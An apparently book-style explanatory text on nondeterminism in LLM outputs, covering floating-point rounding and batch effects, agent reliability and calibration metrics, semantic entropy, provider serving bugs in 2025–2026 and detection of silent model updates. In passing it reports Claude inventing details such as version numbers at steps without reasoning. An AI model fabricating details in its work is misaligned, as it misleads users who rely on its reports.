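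The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Even so, fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI lets developers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results. Much of the remaining variation comes from the arithmetic.

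### Rounding

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. One format can therefore hold both huge and tiny numbers, but the computer has to round most sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format stores as 1250.

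Since the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. With the roughly 16 digits of an ordinary computer calculation:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to a number with 21 digits. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

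A language model adds up long lists of products to calculate its token scores. If it always added them in the same order, the rounding would be the same every time. On a shared server, however, the order depends on how many other people are using the service:

1. The server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because this makes better use of its chips. The number of requests in a batch changes with the load on the server.
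2. The batch size affects how the software divides the additions among a chip's many cores. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals.
3. Adding 100 numbers one by one can give a slightly different total from adding five subtotals of 20 numbers each. The token scores therefore shift a little.
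4. The shift usually has no effect, because one token is clearly ahead. But if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which of them comes first.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer, which can then take a different course.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a near tie between two possible next words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the model picks the most probable word, so the two answers diverged at that point.

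The same question can get different answers because the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, changes how the software groups additions. In normal text generation, the server returns the same answers if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only one request in the batch, so the variation looks random to her. Another common explanation is that chip cores finish in an unpredictable order. However, when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical every time. Making the cores finish in a fixed order would not help if the batch size still changed how the software grouped the additions.

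### How much rounding changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from 2025, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts can greatly overstate how much their content differs.

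A single changed token usually alters all the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then under a changing load. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most of the answers examined differed again almost immediately.

Rounding can also affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues tested four small open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two kinds of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied between setups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. The standard deviation was 1.71 points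 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning first. A long chain of reasoning contains more tokens, which gives more chances for a near tie between possible next tokens.

The 9-point figure is partly due to the small size of the test, in which each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Still, someone comparing two models on a short test could mistake a few points of hardware variation for progress. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits but take up twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

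Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves in four open-weight models, including Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Changes in batch size shifted the probabilities noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. The softmax formula explains why. At temperature 1, if a token's score changes by a small amount Δ, its probability p changes by about

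p(1 − p) × Δ

For p = 0.5 this is 0.25Δ, and for p = 0.99 it is about 0.01Δ, which is 25 times smaller. Fu and colleagues suggest that testers might therefore estimate a model's sensitivity to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run, instead of repeating the question many times. This requires a service that returns log probabilities.

### The cost of identical answers

Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change slows the software, because it can no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest. In a test with the smaller Qwen-3-8B on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

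On a shared server, one customer who needs identical answers can slow down everyone else. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch ran on slower software and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42, a proposed system, generates text at full speed and then recalculates, in fixed-size blocks, the tokens of requests that need determinism. If a token doesn't match, the system returns to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. This makes determinism practical for work such as audits and software tests, where people need to reproduce a result exactly.

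### When variation is useful

Joshi and colleagues argue that language models should not give identical answers by default. A language model calculates probabilities for many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides how uncertain the choice was. Variation can also improve accuracy. A method called self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, which has raised scores on school mathematics problems.

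Their other main argument is that testing at temperature zero can miss safety problems. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of 200 answers at the temperature its users get. A tester who samples 500 answers at that temperature has a 92% chance of seeing the advice at least once. A tester using temperature zero would probably never see it, however often they repeated the test.

These are good reasons for sampling, but they don't justify variation from rounding. A deterministic server can still draw 500 different answers from 500 different seeds, and the tester can recreate any of them to study it. Rounding adds noise that nobody chose or can reproduce. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two sources, but much of their argument is against always picking the most likely token, which deterministic serving does not require.

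Self-consistency can also lower accuracy. If a model can give only two answers and is right in 40% of runs, a majority vote of five runs is right only 32% of the time. If it is right in 60% of runs, the vote is right 68% of the time. Voting reinforces the most common answer even when it is wrong, so it can turn instability into bias, as a temperature of zero can.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards of stability. The strictest requires identical text. A looser one requires each answer to appear as often in one test as in the next, and the loosest requires only the same meaning. The benefit claimant needs the loosest standard, because the explanation may vary as long as the sum does not. An auditor who tracks a service over time also needs stable frequencies, since a rise in wrong sums from 5% to 15% of runs would matter even if the most common answer stayed correct.

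### Wording

Rewording a question can change the answer even with a temperature of zero and deterministic arithmetic, because a model calculates its scores from the tokens it receives, and a reworded question contains different tokens. In the political quizzes in the previous section, models' positions depended on how the instructions were phrased.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, measures this sensitivity by comparing accuracy on reworded and original tasks:

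prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks

The score cannot exceed 1, and a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. One original question asked for the latest census population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version read "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

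Sensitivity to such changes varied widely among the 15 models tested, and the newest generally did only modestly better. Most leading models handled the changes well in a customer-service test, but several did much worse on open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage in customer service because the system has only a few valid actions to choose from. In a web search, a slightly different reading can lead to different pages, and the mistake then grows with each step.

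The measure has two weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to preserve every detail, but if it occasionally dropped one, any resulting change in performance would be wrongly attributed to the tested model. The ratio also compares only averages. A model that passes only the first 50 of 100 original tasks and only the last 50 of the reworded ones scores a perfect 1, although every result has changed. To detect this, a tester has to compare results task by task and subtract the changes that occur without any rewording, as in the paired tests of demographic bias.

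### Outcome consistency

Average accuracy also hides variation between runs. Two services could both succeed in 50% of attempts even if one always passes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, while the other passes each task half the time.

Outcome consistency distinguishes them. The tester runs each task several times, calculates the share of successes p for each task, and averages over all T tasks:

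outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if it always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | Steady service | Erratic service |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs of a random task | 50% | 97% |
| Chance of five successes in a row on a random task | 50% | 3% |

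The operator of the steady service can find out which tasks it fails and give those to staff. This does not work for the erratic service, because any task may fail next time. But if the operator can reliably check results, as is often possible with computer code, the erratic service may be more useful, because the operator can rerun a task until it succeeds. That would happen within five attempts 97% of the time.

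The chance that two runs of the same task end the same way is, on average, (1 + consistency) / 2, so at a consistency of 0.64, two runs agree 82% of the time. A service that fails every task has a consistency of 1, because all its runs end the same way.

Small numbers of runs make a model look more consistent than it is. Five flips of a fair coin can never produce exactly half heads. The possible results contribute:

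| Successes in five runs | Probability for a coin-flip task | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2, although the true consistency is 0. In general, with K independent runs per task,

average measured score = true consistency + (1 − true consistency) / K

A measured 0.6 from five runs therefore suggests a true value of about 0.5. Measured differences between models also shrink by a fifth, so a true gain of 0.10 is measured as 0.08.

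### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues used this measure in the broadest of the experiments on consistency discussed here. They tested agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The 15 models came out between March 2024 and May 2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 with and without extra reasoning, o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo
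- Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent must change bookings or issue refunds according to company rules. An earlier review found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

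Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, but ran reasoning models on their default settings. It also tested the five rewordings, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of data, for example by writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models, and the newest were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability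 than in accuracy.

Some of this variation came from outside the models being tested. Web pages can change between runs, and the airline's simulated customers can phrase their requests differently. The effect on users is the same whatever the cause, but a developer fixing the problem would need to separate the causes.

The team's overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings, rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy arises because most models already coped almost perfectly with failing tools and changed formats, so two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise. Outcome consistency improved little despite having plenty of room to rise.

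### Stated confidence

An unreliable service does less harm if it warns users when it is likely to be wrong. For this its confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the calibration error:

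| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

Here the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. The study subtracts this from 1 to get a calibration score of 0.89.

Good calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination measures how often a correct answer receives a higher rating than a wrong one. The Brier score covers both qualities by averaging the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the model that always states 70%, it is

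0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A model with the same accuracy that gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 30% to its wrong ones scores 0.03, where lower is better. The study again subtracts this score from 1.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was even consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, however, overconfidence remained severe, with only modest improvement in the newer Claude models. Discrimination improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings were almost useless for deciding which results to trust, and only those from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly useful. A company could therefore have a fairly good idea of how many of its agent's results were wrong without knowing which ones.

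Errors in a test can also make a model look overconfident. Calibration scores were worse on the full set of 50 airline tasks because an agent that was confident and right lost points whenever the answer key was wrong.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. This is their response to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a model that never fails would be reliable, but current models are far from that point.

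The objection is partly right even when accuracy is below 100%, because higher accuracy raises the minimum possible outcome consistency. If the average success rate is a, that minimum is (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. But two services with the same accuracy can still differ considerably in consistency. One that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a given task, while one that always fails the same 5% of tasks and succeeds on the rest has a 95% chance on a random task. Consistency is therefore worth measuring separately even at accuracy levels that would please most companies.

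The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be nearly useless, and an agent that always followed the same steps might handle surprises badly. The reply is that users can give each measure a different weight or leave it out. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall score less useful, because a ranking based on equal weights may not suit any particular use.

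Engineers might object to the word "reliability" here. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines it as dependable performance over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, supported by clear evidence. By this definition, five runs on two benchmarks prove little about a deployed service, whose users and tools differ from those in the test. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and a justified refusal to answer as a success. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call their measures a working version. They argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an AI agent or which tasks it should expect, so measurement has to start before the formal theory is complete.

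The study also has narrower limits. It used one set of supporting software per benchmark, and other software might change the results. Each of the 26 airline tasks makes up almost 4% of the τ-bench score. The temperature of zero may also have made the models look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures some tasks need for good accuracy.

### Detecting errors through disagreement

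Variation can signal errors, because if a model gives several different answers to a factual question, most of them must be wrong. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, described earlier, applies this idea by withholding an answer when two attempts disagree.

Comparing the texts directly would produce too many warnings, because the same fact can appear in many phrasings. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in Nature in 2024, compares meanings instead. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, usually with a language model as the judge. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

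semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. (A more precise version uses the token probabilities as well.) Suppose the claimant's true entitlement is £100 and the tester samples ten answers:

| Meaning of the ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| All say £100, in different words | 0 | Right |
| Nine say £100, one says £90 | 0.33 | Right |
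| Four say £80, three say £100, three say £120 | 1.09 | Wrong |
| All say £90, in different words | 0 | Wrong |

Semantic entropy correctly flags the third row, where the service could decline to answer or pass the question to a person. It misses the error in the last row because it detects instability, and a consistently wrong answer gets the same score as ten correct ones.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Judging from Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the safeguard reduced its wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%. Checking for disagreement caught roughly two thirds of the errors but also discarded some correct answers. In the remaining third, the model evidently gave a wrong answer twice.

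The sampling settings also affect the result. At temperature zero, a model that gives two sums similar probabilities would produce the likelier one nearly every time, so the samples would not show its uncertainty. Grouping can also err by separating compatible answers. A birth in Queens implies a birth in New York City, but not the reverse, so a strict judge would put the two answers about Feynman in different groups although both are true.

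Rabanser and colleagues used agents' own confidence ratings because companies usually can't see the internal calculations of commercial models. Anyone can also sample ten answers through a standard interface and count how many different meanings they have, so the researchers' claim that self-rating is the only method available there is too strong. Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as getting one, and it suits questions better than actions, since an airline can't issue a refund ten times to check whether its agent is sure.

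Retrieval can make a model more likely to repeat the same error across samples, because every sample may draw on the same outdated page. The answers will then probably agree, and only a comparison with current guidance will reveal the mistake.

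## How updates and serving faults degrade a live service

An AI service's answers vary even when the service itself is unchanged, and most services change often. Providers retrain models, rewrite the software on their servers and adjust instructions and settings, often without changing the product's name. Some of these changes make the answers worse, and a provider can take weeks to find out why.

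### What can change behind one name

A service has at least six layers that its provider can change separately. The two January 2026 examples in this table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Layer | What it determines | A documented change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The token scores, which the model calculates from these learned numbers | The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 |
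| Numerical precision | How many digits the arithmetic keeps | Anthropic's move of some token-selection steps to 32-bit numbers in 2025 |
| Serving software | Which server handles a request, and how it picks tokens | The misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including tone | A more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant, 22 January 2026 |
| Default settings | How long the model reasons, unless the user chooses | Shorter reasoning for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 10 January 2026 |
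| Memory handling | Which earlier messages and reasoning the model receives again | The summaries with which OpenAI's coding tool Codex replaces long conversations |

OpenAI shortened the reasoning for the "Standard" and "Light" settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the reasoning for "Extended", the setting for people who want the model to think longer, and corrected the mistake 25 days later.

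Serving software may pass a request to a different model. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Codex user posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. We can't tell from one log how often this happened.

Developers can protect themselves against some of these changes by requesting a fixed version of a model through its API, the channel through which their software sends it requests. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but this promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the token-selection software. If a fixed version starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers a change in this surrounding infrastructure the most likely cause.

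A model's name can mislead users about whether it refers to a fixed version. The ID claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date but refers to one fixed version, while claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated version of that model. OpenAI's gpt-5.2-chat-latest is also a pointer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, developers could use this ID to access GPT-5.2 Instant as updated by OpenAI on 10 February 2026.

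In 2023, OpenAI said that for fixed versions "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", as quoted in a forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. It now warns developers in *Advanced usage* that necessary changes to its configurations can alter the outputs. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* estimates that the numerical configuration may change a few times a year.

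GOV.UK Chat's pilot used a date-stamped version of Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the weights constant. Two months before the pilot, some users had received worse answers from Sonnet 4 even though its weights had not changed.

### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells access to it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints of August and September 2025 to three bugs in this infrastructure.

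The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic, which sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

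About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect this many people because each user sends so many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The requests were not actually independent, because once a wrong server had answered, it was likely to get the follow-up messages too. Some users were therefore affected much more than others.

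The second bug corrupted the model's output. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that run on Google chips, and a speed optimization occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The models calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for Google's chips, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens at temperature zero in December 2024 and had added a workaround.

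In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding another fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, losing the top token at temperature 1 would raise the second token's chance from 20% to 56%.

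This fault was very hard to reproduce. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it depended on which operations ran before and after it. Even turning on debugging tools could change its behavior, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

| Bug | Began (2025) | Ended | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 4–16 September, later on Amazon's cloud | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
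| Corrupted text | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | A small subset of users; share not published |
| Lost tokens | 25 or 26 August (the report gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; share not published |

The bugs' reach also depended on where people bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs affected neither platform.

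### Three product changes in 2026

The next episode left the API untouched. Its causes lay in Claude Code and two related products, in the software that gives the model its instructions, its tools and its record of the session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes:

| Change | Began (2026) | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
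| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on answer length | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and announced the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the old default.

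The second change contained a bug. Claude normally sees its earlier reasoning at every step of a session, so it knows why it edited a file or ran a command. The servers keep a processed copy of this history so that the next request takes less processing, but after an hour's pause the copy is gone and they have to process everything again. To save time, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program deleted it at every later step and kept only the most recent block. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked the reasons for what it had done, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also meant that the stored copies no longer matched the history, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

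The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit, which had been in force for four days. The drop was far smaller than the loss many users described.

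### Why the tests passed

Averages dilute a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a service succeeds at 90% of tasks and a fault cuts this to 60% for 5% of requests. The average is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%, only 1.5 points lower. In general,

drop in the average = share of requests affected × drop among those requests

The next table applies this to other shares, including the two known for Sonnet 4. The 30-point loss is invented because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. The last column shows how many tasks a tester would need before and after the fault to have an 80% chance of noticing it. It uses the sample-size formula from the section on unequal treatment, with p midway between the two success rates.

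| Share affected | Average success | Drop | Tasks needed in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.8% | 0.24 points | about 250,000 |
| 5% | 88.5% | 1.5 points | about 6,700 |
| 16% | 85.2% | 4.8 points | about 740 |
| 100% | 60% | 30 points | about 33 |

Testing each group of servers separately corresponds to the last row, where a few dozen tasks are enough to detect the fault. A company that checks only the overall average could miss the same fault for weeks, while a user whose conversation stays on a faulty server sees failures rise from 10% to 40%.

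Even a very large test will miss a fault if it never creates the conditions that trigger it. In 2026 the loss of reasoning occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a fresh session each time would miss it. Anthropic called this a corner case, but it was normal use for the programmer Willison (2026), who wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

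Anthropic's staff also used different versions of Claude Code from the public. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

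Tests in 2025 could miss a wrong token if they scored only the final result, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong.

The complaints were hard to interpret. Some users of any large service are unhappy on any given day, and in both years Anthropic at first could not tell the early reports from this normal variation. Because the faults overlapped and affected different people, one user reported bad answers while another saw nothing wrong. An outage is much easier to spot because failed conversations show up as errors, while a server that delivers a bad answer records a success. When a capacity shortage made conversations fail on ChatGPT's paid plans on 10 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) restored service in 105 minutes.

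### What users suspected

By April 2026 many users believed that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product. The company's changing explanations added to the suspicion. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, then defended some changes as improvements for users, and only later admitted three mistakes.

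Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it deliberately made Claude Code reason less by default. It gave long waits and users' usage limits as its reasons. It also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but no published evidence shows that it made the change to save computing power. The users who suspected a deliberate reduction in reasoning were therefore right about one of the three causes, though not necessarily about the motive.

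The most detailed diagnosis came from Stella Laurenzo, who audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the version of the analysis that benvanik posted, linked the decline to a 12 February update that hid Claude's reasoning from users.

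Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that this update had changed only the display. The logs on users' computers no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone analysing those logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He pointed instead to two other changes. Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to think since 9 February, and the default effort had dropped to medium in early March. He defended medium as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic reversed that judgment within days.

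So the audit correctly found that something had gone wrong but probably misidentified the cause. It also described a decline that began in February, before any of the three confirmed changes. In another exchange, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high throughout. Claude had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, at steps where it had done no reasoning, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected the feature that lets the model choose how long to think. Anthropic's report does not list that feature among the causes, so the report's explanation may be incomplete.

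Outside measurements did little to settle the matter. Nolan cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but she doesn't describe the method. She also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. These figures compare different models, so they don't show that any one of them got worse in March or April.

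### Repairs, and reports from other companies

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed. It developed tests that better distinguish working from broken servers and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live.

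Such tests would not necessarily catch the faults of 2026, because a model tested through the API was working normally. The second set of remedies therefore concerns the product:

- More employees use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to its system prompt goes through a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
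- Changes that might make Claude less capable reach users gradually, after a waiting period and more tests.
- The tool that reviews new code can see more of the surrounding software. With this extra context, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, although Opus 4.6 did not.

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found several small causes but no single large one (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Accuracy also fell each time Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI removed the old hardware, improved the summaries and moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers.

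In 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI published a similar account of its GLM-5 models, which had produced garbled and repetitive text for some programmers. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers could not reproduce the problem until they simulated heavy traffic, and even then it appeared in only three to five of every 10,000 requests. Under load, the servers sometimes reused a piece of memory before an earlier request had finished writing to it, or read stored data before it had fully loaded.

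Zhipu found a warning sign in speculative decoding, where a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. The model accepted very few guesses when the text was garbled and nearly all of them when the text was repetitive. The company now stops an answer when the acceptance rate is abnormally low or high. Because this method checks each answer separately, it can detect rare faults that would be lost in an average.

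OpenAI disclosed much less about a fault in May 2026. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of Codex announced fixes for two issues that could explain why GPT-5.5 had performed worse in Codex for about 48 hours. OpenAI did not publish a full report, and customers never learned which layer had failed.

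## Detecting unannounced changes in a hosted model

Customers who suspect that a hosted model has changed can't inspect it, because it runs on the provider's computers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered model names with dates or other version labels, and seven published safety measurements. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the safety documents. Outsiders therefore have to detect changes from the model's answers.

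Because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the tester has to compare two output distributions, P and Q. An output distribution gives the probability of every possible answer to a prompt. P might describe a hosted model in January and Q the same model in March. Or P might come from weights the tester downloaded, and Q from a company that sells access to the same model. The model counts as unchanged if P and Q are equal for every prompt.

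The tester sees only samples of the model's answers. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers "£100" in 10 of 20 runs in January and in 13 of 20 in March. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the counts were 100 and 130 out of 200, the p-value would be about 0.002, which would be much stronger evidence of a real change.

### Repeating a benchmark

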